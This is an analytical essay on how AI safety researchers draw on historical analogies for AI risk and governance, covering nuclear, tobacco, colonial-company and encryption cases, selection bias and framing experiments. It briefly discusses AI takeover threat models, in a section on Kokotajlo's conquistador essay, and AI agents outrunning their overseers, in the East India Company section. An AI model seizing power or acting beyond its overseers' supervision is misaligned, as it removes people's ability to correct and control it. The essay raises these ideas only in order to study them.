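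Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for nuclear technology turns out not to suit AI. For example, several researchers conclude that methods for counting nuclear material won't work on software. The nuclear case prompted the question, but their conclusion rests on facts about software, and someone who had never heard of nuclear inspectors could reach it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the 1946 idea of international control of atomic energy for use with new technologies. The original plan is evidence that governments can consider international control, but not that it would work.

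### What a list of disasters leaves out

Even when a case is evidence, the way researchers choose it can distort what they learn. Suppose they want to know whether ignoring warnings leads to disaster. They have records of 200 hazardous projects, 20 of which ended in disaster. Managers ignored warnings in 18 of those 20, and also in 120 of the 180 that ended safely.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Risk of disaster |
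|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers ignored warnings | 18 | 120 | 138 | 13% |
| Managers did not ignore warnings | 2 | 60 | 62 | 3% |
| All projects | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |

Of the 138 projects that ignored warnings, 120 came to no harm. Someone who reads only the 20 disaster reports will find ignored warnings in 90 percent of them, and may conclude that ignoring a warning nearly always leads to disaster. Disaster was about four times as likely in projects that ignored warnings as in the others, but nobody could have learned that from the disaster reports. The reports would have looked the same if managers had ignored warnings in 162 of the 180 safe projects, and the risk would then have been 10 percent whether they ignored warnings or not.

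This mistake is called selection on the outcome. *Thinking Clearly with Data* (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021) illustrates it with two disasters that AI researchers also cite. Cold weather made the seals fail on Challenger, but to show that NASA should have known better than to overrule the engineers, investigators would also have to find out how often engineers raised sound objections before launches that went well. The other disaster is the financial crisis of 2008. Two economists studied every major financial crisis of the past 800 years and found that heavy borrowing, bubbles in asset prices and large current account deficits usually came first. The United States showed the same signs in the late 1990s, but no financial crisis followed when the dot-com bubble burst and shareholders lost about $5 trillion.

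Choosing cases by their outcome can change what researchers conclude. Geddes showed this for political science in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. She tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time her conclusions differed from the original study's.

Critics of case studies can overstate this objection. A close study of one disaster can show how it happened, which a table of 200 projects can't. Vaughan's account of Challenger also contains some of the missing comparison, because she traced how engineers had accepted damaged seals on flights that returned safely. The table's results also depend on which projects researchers include. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that debates about this bias often fail to resolve what the right comparison is. If the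 researchers in the example added 1,000 harmless office-software projects whose managers had ignored warnings, the risk after an ignored warning would fall from 13 percent to less than 2 percent.

For AI, the correction matters more to forecasts than to precautions. A 13 percent chance of disaster is reason enough to heed a warning if the disaster might kill a great many people. But if a writer lists Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal and leaves out the plants and launches where similar pressures did no harm, readers can't tell whether the chance of disaster is 13 percent or 90 percent.

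### What nobody can observe

Even a complete table requires many cases, and some of the events that matter most to AI researchers happened only once. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to find out what the treaty achieved. Vermeer counts the small number of nuclear states as an unequivocal success for governance. President Kennedy had feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only ten have ever acquired it. But Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, because he may have been too pessimistic. Some countries might have decided against the bomb even without the treaty, because it was expensive or because an ally protected them.

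Extinction raises a stranger problem, because it leaves nobody to record it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers fears that a particle collider in the United States might set off a process that destroys the Earth. The Earth's survival so far doesn't by itself show that such processes are rare in nature, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however few such planets there were.

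*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a certain disaster strikes a planet with probability P, and that its inhabitants survive the disaster with probability Q. Among the planets where someone is left to study the past, the share with such a disaster in their history is

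PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If half of all planets suffer the disaster and only a tenth of those have survivors, 9 percent of the remaining civilisations will find it in their past, far below the true rate of 50 percent. If nine tenths have survivors, 47 percent will find it, which is close to the true rate. The decades without a nuclear war are therefore reasonable evidence about the risk of one, because even a terrible war would probably have left some survivors. Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence about dangers that would leave none.

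This weakens a common argument for calm about AI. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) looks at seven upheavals, including the invention of writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, and concludes that societies eventually learned to govern the changes, while allowing that AI may still carry extreme risks. But such a list cannot include the extinction of the civilisation that compiles it. The Aztec state also fell before it could learn to govern one of the listed upheavals, the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492.

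Because the record is missing, estimates of extinction risk have to come mainly from other sources, such as experiments on AI systems and analysis of what those systems could do. The missing record is also no evidence that AI will be fatal.

### Likenesses, differences and conditions

Scholars who advise governments have developed ways to use history more carefully. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, summarises the best-known set, from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first list what they know about a situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list how the two situations are alike and how they differ. May advised them to keep discussing the analogy until they had at least three likenesses and three differences. They also ask what new evidence would change their minds about a presumption.

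Neustadt and May's model of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him against it. They dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. Donato warns against giving this method all the credit for the peaceful outcome. The objection about disasters also applies to the book's evidence, because the book sets one celebrated success against several "horror stories" and leaves out officials who reasoned carefully and failed. The Australian Army Research Centre values the framework but finds the case studies dated and very American.

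A list of similarities and differences doesn't show which of them matter. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) ask people to name the property the comparison depends on. Someone who calls AI the new printing press may be thinking of the volume of text, the speed of change or the threat to established authorities, and each suggests a different policy. Qadri and colleagues also separate effects that follow from how a technology works from effects that depend on circumstances. Printing was bound to produce thousands of identical copies, but it helped split the Catholic Church only because translators put texts into everyday languages and local princes offered protection.

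Vermeer's solution is to make the choice of precedent depend on what AI turns out to be like.

| Technology | Serious risks | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control | When it would be a useful guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track |
| Internet | No | Less so over time | Yes | AI poses little danger |
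| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | AI is dangerous but easy to build |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Mainly as a warning against aggressive controls |

The warning about encryption comes from the United States, which restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. Determined users got it anyway, American software companies probably lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export caused security problems decades later.

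This approach lets people who disagree about AI still agree on what would follow if one of them were right. But each row describes a single technology, so nobody can be sure which of its properties made a policy succeed or fail. Vermeer also chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing to copy them, so the selection may leave out more informative cases.

### Testing the claim that AI needs an IAEA

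Both methods can be tried on the most popular institutional proposal in this literature, a body for AI like the nuclear inspectorate.

| Neustadt and May's heading | AI and nuclear technology |
|---|---|
| Likenesses | A few suppliers control a scarce input; the technology has civilian and military uses; the most advanced work needs large facilities |
| Differences | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it; private companies lead; governments don't agree on the danger |
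| Unclear | Whether engineers can build chips that keep a secure record of their use |
| Presumed | That the IAEA slowed the spread of nuclear weapons |

The proposal meets May's minimum of three likenesses and three differences, which shows that the minimum is a weak test. It is more useful to name the property the comparison depends on, which here is the need for a scarce input. Every new bomb and every new training run needs one, but copying a model does not. The analogy therefore supports inspecting the training of large models, but gives little support to the idea that inspectors could control who has the models afterwards.

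The presumption about the IAEA is plausible but hard to check. The Biological Weapons Convention offers a rough comparison, since it had no inspectorate and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. But laboratories are easier to hide than reactors, so the convention might have failed even with inspectors. The case for an AI inspectorate would be much weaker if someone trained a dangerous model on ordinary computers, and stronger if a chip record survived determined attempts to falsify it.

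Vermeer argues that an IAEA for AI might help if the most capable systems pose grave risks, take great resources to build and depend on hardware that inspectors can track, and if all parties agree that they must prevent certain harms. Vermeer adds that such a body should assure other countries of AI's benefits, so that they have less reason to build their own systems.

Training a leading model does take great resources and many traceable chips. The condition about agreement is further from being met, judging by President Trump's talk of winning superintelligence. Models that anyone can download fall in a different row of Vermeer's table, because people can obtain them without a large data centre. If such models became dangerous, genetic engineering would be the closer precedent, and governments would have to rely more on shared norms among developers and trusted scientific bodies than on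 inspectors.

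## Whether the cases shape the fears or illustrate them

Vermeer's advice to choose a precedent according to what AI turns out to be like assumes that people form a view of AI first and look for a case afterwards. They may often do the reverse. One researcher might read about the Manhattan Project, come to see AI as a race for a decisive weapon, and then write about deterrence. Another might already believe in the race and cite the Manhattan Project because readers know it. Their papers could look identical, so we can't tell from citations alone whether the case or the view came first.

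Whether cases form researchers' beliefs or only illustrate them matters for improving threat models. If cases form beliefs, a course that taught different ones would produce researchers with different worries. Otherwise, new cases would change little beyond the examples in researchers' papers.

### Boxcars and small boats

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented international crisis, in which a small democracy faced attack by a stronger neighbour. Some versions had details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while others recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read a Second World War version recommended stronger intervention than those who read a Vietnam version.

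Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) also describes two studies of American football. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Their experience apparently gave them limited protection against such comparisons. The samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

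The best-known later experiments used metaphors instead of historical cases. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city. All the students saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. In the beast group, 74 percent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. Only 3 percent named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while the great majority named the crime figures.

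In further experiments with people recruited online, a single word, "beast" or "virus", at the start of the report was enough to have an effect. Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect, which suggests that people had to connect the word with crime. The metaphor also affected which topics people chose to investigate. In the beast group, 40 percent chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. This difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. If the same is true of AI, the first historical case that newcomers read about may matter more than later ones, because it affects how they interpret what they read next.

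Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. In those two, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. A list of disasters might likewise make readers more worried about AI regardless of which disasters it contains.

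Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. People rated it as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform in 2011, but as closer to reform in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found a small effect in their own new data and in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues. Under the old coding, the combined data had shown an effect in the opposite direction, so the result depends heavily on how researchers classify a single answer. A second new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed answer and offered only street patrols and education.

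| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 485 students, own proposals | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| 2011, 253 people online, one-word metaphor | 71% | 54% | 17 points |
| 2014 data, 876 people online, recoded answers | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| 2014 data, 521 people online, two choices | 61% | 53% | 8 points |

In the last of these experiments, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, so party mattered much more than the metaphor. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found a similar effect among 115 people. It was statistically significant only when they left out answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform, and then only on a lenient test for an effect in one direction.

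*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of many experiments and found that metaphors in political discourse shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with literal descriptions. The effects were larger when a metaphor organised the whole account than when it appeared only in particular words. A journalist can, for example, describe an election as a contest without using any words from sport. A historical case comes with actors and an outcome, so it is more like an organising idea than like the single word "beast", and it might have a larger effect than the crime metaphors did.

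The participants in these experiments had never thought about the invented crisis or city before. AI safety researchers may spend years arguing about a threat model, and many know cases that support different conclusions. So the experiments are probably a better guide to how a comparison affects a student or a politician than to how it affects an established researcher.

### What Korea did in 1965

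In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. Johnson invoked Munich in public, but politicians often use history to justify decisions they have already made. Using declassified documents and interviews, Khong found that officials also relied on historical analogies in private.

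Khong argues that these analogies helped officials decide what kind of conflict they faced, how much was at stake, and which options were likely to work, morally acceptable or too dangerous. The most influential, Korea, made Vietnam look like an invasion by a communist neighbour instead of a civil war, and suggested that American troops could stop it. It also gave officials reason to fear that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced towards its border. In Khong's view, the aim of containing communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he rejected the heavier bombing and larger mobilisation that some advisers wanted. The fear of drawing in China again explains that choice better.

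George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He told his colleagues that South Vietnam was not Korea, partly because South Korea had had a much more stable government, but he didn't persuade them. Dien Bien Phu counted against escalation, which Ball opposed, and the supporters of escalation favoured Korea, so both sides may have chosen cases that fitted their existing views. Private use of an analogy doesn't prove that it had any influence, since officials also have to persuade one another in private.

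Khong's method is still useful for AI. It involves finding a detail of a decision that follows from the historical case but not from beliefs people already held. For example, if researchers who start from the Manhattan Project expect the state to take over AI development, and people with similar views of AI who start from other cases do not, the Manhattan Project probably contributed to that expectation.

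### Conclusions that came first

Some of the best evidence comes from AI safety researchers' own comments on how they came to use a case. Kokotajlo wrote his essay on the conquistadors to rebut other researchers' view of how much power an AI takeover would need. At the time, he had read only encyclopedia articles about the conquests. He had already chosen Cortés and Pizarro and wanted a third example to complete the set, and he first heard of Afonso on the day he began writing. He read three long histories afterwards and decided his original argument was right.

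This suggests that the conclusion came before most of the history. The cases could still have changed Kokotajlo's mind, because he might have looked for a third conqueror and found none, and for a time he narrowed his conclusion in response to the disease objection. But someone who reads history to check an argument he has already published has a motive to notice what supports it. Part of the argument was also hard to disprove with historical evidence, because Kokotajlo attributed the conquests partly to superior cunning but wrote that if he was wrong about this, his conclusion was even stronger.

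People discussing AI had used similar examples informally before the essay appeared, and a forum member who helped promote it expected it to become a common reference for those examples. The essay gave these people more detail for a comparison they already made.

COVID-19 is a better test in one respect, because no researcher chose it to support an argument. Krakovna, who drew lessons from the pandemic for a slow AI takeoff, found the response to it only mildly surprising and called it a "minor update" in assessing AI risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, was already pessimistic, and the pandemic only gave him a clearer picture of how institutions would fail.

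The same event can shape a newcomer's view but only illustrate a veteran's, because people with firm views should change them only slightly after an event they expected. Suppose that a failure like the one in 2020 is 90 percent likely if institutions are too weak to handle AI, and 60 percent likely if they are strong enough. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought it equally likely that institutions were weak or strong should become 60 percent confident that they are weak. Someone who was already 95 percent confident should move only to about 97 percent.

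At least one reader reported a larger influence. A forum moderator who recommended Krakovna's post had found the American response to COVID-19 fairly important for predicting how the country might respond to AI. Shah noted that the pandemic could also support optimism, because people had kept deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, and one could infer that humanity would also prevent the worst outcomes from AI. Shah didn't accept this inference, but it shows that readers could easily draw the conclusion they preferred from the pandemic.

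Wei Dai asked whether the pandemic had changed experts' estimates of AI risk, which he thought had generally been between 1 and 10 percent. Another reader disputed that this had ever been the usual range among safety researchers. Nobody could measure how much the estimates had changed without an agreed record of the earlier ones.

The 2025 study *From tools to thieves* collects the public's metaphors for AI because they can reveal perceptions that people find hard to put into words. A researcher's favourite historical case might reveal their beliefs in the same way. Someone who keeps returning to Chernobyl, for example, may have distrusted large organisations long before learning about the accident.

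### Names from the nuclear age

Hatz found that studies of nuclear history shifted their focus from the 1940s towards later treaties and regulation. Researchers were asking different questions about the same history, as one would expect if they choose cases to suit their current view of AI.

Proposals that copy nuclear institutions by name are evidence that the historical cases influence what researchers propose. Hatz lists plans based on the IAEA, the Manhattan Project, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's plan, participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that don't join.

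The plan's combination of restrictions and sharing resembles the bargain in nuclear treaties, which offered peaceful technology to countries that gave up weapons. Someone who wanted only to prevent dangerous AI could have proposed the restrictions alone, so nuclear history probably influenced the plan's design, whether or not it influenced O'Keefe's view of the danger. Other proposals may use historical names as little more than labels for ideas their supporters already held, such as the IAEA for inspections or CERN for a shared research laboratory.

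Researchers have also drawn opposite strategies from the same history. The plan for mutual sabotage adapts the Cold War theory of deterrence. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, instead studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, to learn when rivals might help each other make AI safe. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

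People who have studied nuclear history disagree more than they would if that history determined their conclusions. Their earlier views about rivalry between the United States and China probably affect which part of the Cold War they find relevant. But both strategies are about relations between governments, so a shared case may limit the questions researchers ask even when they disagree about the answers.

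### Beliefs, research agendas and persuasion

Even if a case has little effect on how dangerous researchers think AI is, it can still affect what they study or how they persuade others. Maas, who wrote LawAI's review of comparisons for AI, describes five stages at which metaphors and analogies can influence a technology.

| Stage | What a comparison can affect | Maas's example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Which projects attract engineers and investors | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model |
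| Study of impacts | Which academic fields become involved, and with what methods | Comparing software code with legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study its social effects |
| Regulatory agenda | Which problems officials take up | Emphasis on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, but worked less well against "killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Which remedies seem suitable | Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development |
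| Legislation and courts | How laws apply to something new | Opponents of AI image generators call them collage tools; defenders compare them to an inspector who takes measurements of art |

The first two stages matter most for research agendas. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison between minds and machines, and Soviet researchers worked on managing large systems instead of building thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "artificial intelligence" until 1987. The rejection was politically motivated, however, so it is hard to say how much the comparison itself mattered.

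Many of Maas's examples have this problem. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts Maas's argument that the word "cyberspace" encouraged people to see the internet as a domain of conflict, like land or sea, and so helped to justify creating US Cyber Command. But military leaders who wanted a role in cybersecurity had their own reasons to favour that picture, so the metaphor may have helped them win the argument without giving them the idea.

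Researchers can also use historical cases to persuade outsiders, even if those cases did not persuade the researchers themselves. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already took seriously. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. It is unknown whether the comparison changed her mind or affected European policy.

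An illustration meant for outsiders can later influence the field. A student with no firm view of AI yet may read the overview of AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues and join the field partly because of what its stories suggest. Researchers who chose cases to fit their beliefs could thus pass on both to people who never saw the original reasons.

### How researchers could find out

Asking researchers what influenced them probably won't settle whether the cases shaped their fears or only illustrate them. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that metaphors for crime affected even people who couldn't remember them. Researchers might also forget a book that influenced them, or credit one with a belief they already held.

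Dated reading histories would be more reliable than memory. Researchers could record what they read and, at regular intervals, how likely they think various AI disasters are and which remedies they favour. Old forum posts and reading notes could partly fill the gap for people who kept no record. If someone thought an arms race more likely soon after reading Rhodes, and similar people who hadn't read him showed no change, that would suggest influence but not prove it, because people often choose books about subjects that have already begun to worry them.

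Analysts could also code many texts, noting when each author first described a threat model and first cited a case for it. Bareis and colleagues offer a partial example in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They looked for the papers' hidden assumptions and did not trace changes in individual authors' views. A study of historical cases would also have to include forums and blogs, where much of the argument about AI safety takes place and posts have exact dates.

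Only an experiment could separate the effect of a case from the reasons that led someone to read about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a suitable design. Its participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and then answered the questions again. One packet contained articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all. To test historical cases, experimenters could randomly assign people to read about the atomic bomb, Chernobyl or the electrification of factories. Another group would need to read about AI's dangers without any history, since the crime experiments suggest that reading about a danger can change people's views by itself.

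The questions should cover what might fail, who would cause the failure, how quickly it would happen and which remedy would help, because a case could change people's answers to any of these without changing their overall level of fear. Experimenters should also repeat the questions months later to find out whether the effect lasts.

Finding enough established researchers would be difficult. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 600 people in each, roughly the whole staff of AI safety organisations in 2025, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference like the one in the later crime experiment. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would reduce the number needed, but applicants to introductory courses would still be more practical to recruit. They are also more likely than established researchers to be undecided about AI, so a historical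 case could change their views more.

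## Informative cases that are rarely used

If the cases people read about affect which dangers they expect from AI, their threat models could omit dangers that the usual cases don't illustrate. But AI safety researchers would learn nothing from most of the episodes they haven't written about. A case belongs in this section only if it shares some causal feature with AI that the canonical cases lack, such as a private company in charge, and a search of AI safety writing turns up little about it.

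A web search found that AI safety researchers already cite several of the cases often suggested as neglected. Failing to find a case is weaker evidence about whether it is used, because a search in English can easily miss a book chapter, a talk or anything in Chinese.

### Leaded petrol and tobacco

In December 1921 the American engineer Thomas Midgley announced that traces of lead in petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel too early. People had long known that lead was poisonous (Sutton, *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*). Workers who handled the additive died in 1924, and at a one-day hearing in 1925 many experts warned of the likely effects on public health (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry ignored early warnings and financed scientists willing to support it. About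 90 percent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. Phase-outs began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollution.

This kind of harm is hard to see. Suppose that scores on an intelligence test average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and that lead lowers everyone's score by 3 points. No parent would notice the change in a child, but the share of people who score below 70 would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 percent, an increase of more than half. Only someone who compared large groups could find it. An AI product that slightly weakened its users' judgement could likewise do great damage without causing a single incident to investigate, unlike the bombs, meltdowns and crashes in most AI safety writing.

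Writers on AI risk already use leaded petrol as a case, however. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Midgley in a parable in Chapter 12 of their 2025 book, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race* on the book's website. The India's World review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that Midgley took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting leaded petrol as safe. The case also appears in the title of a 2024 Changing Lanes essay, *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, whose writer was taking a course from the Center for AI Safety.

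The book's website uses Midgley to explain how inventors persuade themselves that something dangerous is safe. It also cites the rocket pioneer Max Valier, who died when one of his engines exploded in 1930, and the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose work helped others argue that cigarettes might not cause cancer. Midgley's case is therefore familiar as a story about self-deception, but much less familiar as an example of slow harm that only statistics can reveal.

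Tobacco is even easier to find in writing about AI. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Their companies' own research confirmed the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes an executive's remark that "doubt is our product". The companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets, which became compulsory in 1966, and fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest agreed to pay the states at least $200 billion over 25 years. The California report concludes that AI developers should disclose their own risk assessments and let outsiders verify them, though it doesn't suggest that developers share the tobacco companies' motives.

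*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenges readers to tell recent statements against AI regulation from old ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In one of the old statements, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 opposed acting without "reasonably positive evidence." The paper argues that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating AI may never get it, because companies hold much of the information, and that the first rules should therefore require companies to produce evidence.

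Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares how tobacco and technology companies fund universities, and is unusually open about its two reasons for the comparison. The first is that historians have studied tobacco thoroughly, which helps researchers know what to look for. The second is that readers already dislike tobacco companies' funding of research, which may make them examine technology companies more critically. That dislike would make the comparison persuasive even if it were inaccurate.

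The comparison fails in one important respect. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that tobacco companies spread doubt about the dangers of their product, whereas AI companies talk constantly about dangers that might come later. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who expected AI companies to behave like tobacco companies would not have predicted this. The tobacco case is probably a better guide to harms that would lose a company customers or get it sued now.

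### The company that governed Bengal

In 1756 the East India Company was an English trading business with a few fortified settlements in India. That year the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, retook the town and then plotted against the nawab with the nawab's bankers and one of his generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the nawab's army out of the battle. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab in return for enormous payments. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and it used the money to hire more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of nearly 200,000.

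The East India Company's directors in London had not planned to conquer India, and they often complained about the cost of the Company's wars. A letter from India took around six months to arrive, so they usually learned of a war after their agents had started it. When famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769–70, the Company kept collecting taxes. Parliament began to supervise the Company in 1773, after the Company had asked the government for a loan, but many members of Parliament owned its shares. Britain did not end the Company's rule until 1858, after a large rebellion.

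The East India Company gradually took over the work of a government while still paying dividends, whereas companies in most canonical cases do little except cause accidents. An AI company could gain a similar position if a state came to rely on its systems to collect taxes, direct soldiers and advise ministers, and nobody else could run those systems. The East India Company's directors also couldn't supervise their agents in Calcutta, because the post was so slow that the agents acted months before a reply could reach them. In a roughly similar way, a company may be unable to supervise AI agents that act much faster than its staff can read.

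AI safety researchers appear to have written little about this case in detail, though people have suggested it in forum discussions of the Spanish conquests. Critics do compare technology companies with colonial traders, but mostly to condemn how the companies obtain data and cheap labour.

The East India Company had advantages that no AI company has, including a royal charter, help from the Royal Navy and an opponent whose empire was already breaking up. It also conquered people abroad who had no say in Parliament. An AI company that tried to dominate its own country would face a government that could seize its data centres. The case therefore fits a smaller country that depends on a foreign AI supplier better than it fits the United States.

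### Encryption as a munition

For decades American law put encryption in the same category as tanks and missiles, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The export rules didn't restrict printed books, so supporters published PGP's code on paper, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish his own encryption program, the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that the Constitution protects computer code as speech, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

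In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let police with a court order decrypt them. Technology companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned the plan in 1996. The government removed most of the remaining export controls on encryption in 2000.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption, keeping many ordinary foreign users on weak encryption for several years, although anyone determined to get the strong kind could do so. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

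Anyone can copy encryption software or an AI model at almost no cost, which is not true of uranium. The people who defeated the controls on encryption were mostly academics, businesses and hobbyists who believed they were defending free speech and privacy. Many developers of open AI models hold similar beliefs and may resist controls on AI for the same reasons.

Encryption has not been neglected either. It is one of Vermeer's four precedents, and GovAI's study of general-purpose technologies also covers it. But newcomers are less likely to come across it, because neither the BlueDot reading nor the other texts compared earlier use it as a main case.

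Encryption is a better precedent for AI research and small models than for the largest systems. Activists could print an encryption algorithm on a T-shirt, but a leading model has far too many weights to print, and running it takes specialised chips. Strong encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, so the world arguably gained when controls on it failed. Nobody could count on a similar gain if controls failed on a model that helps people make weapons.

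### INTELSAT and the sharing of satellites

In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Instead it joined European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964 to found INTELSAT, an international organisation that would own the network. INTELSAT launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

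Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the American government chose to share satellite communications with other countries. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network serving only rich countries.

The voting rules gave the United States a majority but not complete control. Members voted in proportion to their use of the network. The Americans had about 60 percent of the votes at first and were guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the Europeans held up a budget, contract or launch for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States got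 these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and from 1973 it could cast no more than 40 percent of the votes.

INTELSAT also shared some technology and withheld the rest. American and British engineers taught other countries how to build and run ground stations, and by 1979 even the Soviet Union and Cuba had stations that used the network. But the United States restricted exports of launch equipment, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. AI developers might similarly share useful applications while withholding the weights of their most capable models.

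INTELSAT is no longer "under-discussed", the term Forethought used for it in March 2025. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from January 2026, bases its proposal on INTELSAT, and other writers now list INTELSAT beside the Manhattan Project and CERN.

INTELSAT is limited evidence about cooperation between rivals, because its founders were American allies and the Soviet Union launched a competing network in 1971. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories provide a closer example. Between 1994 and 1999, their scientists worked together on ways to guard and track nuclear material, and built a demonstration site in Beijing. The exchange ended after a congressional report accused China of using such contacts to steal nuclear secrets, although critics have since discredited many of the report's main claims.

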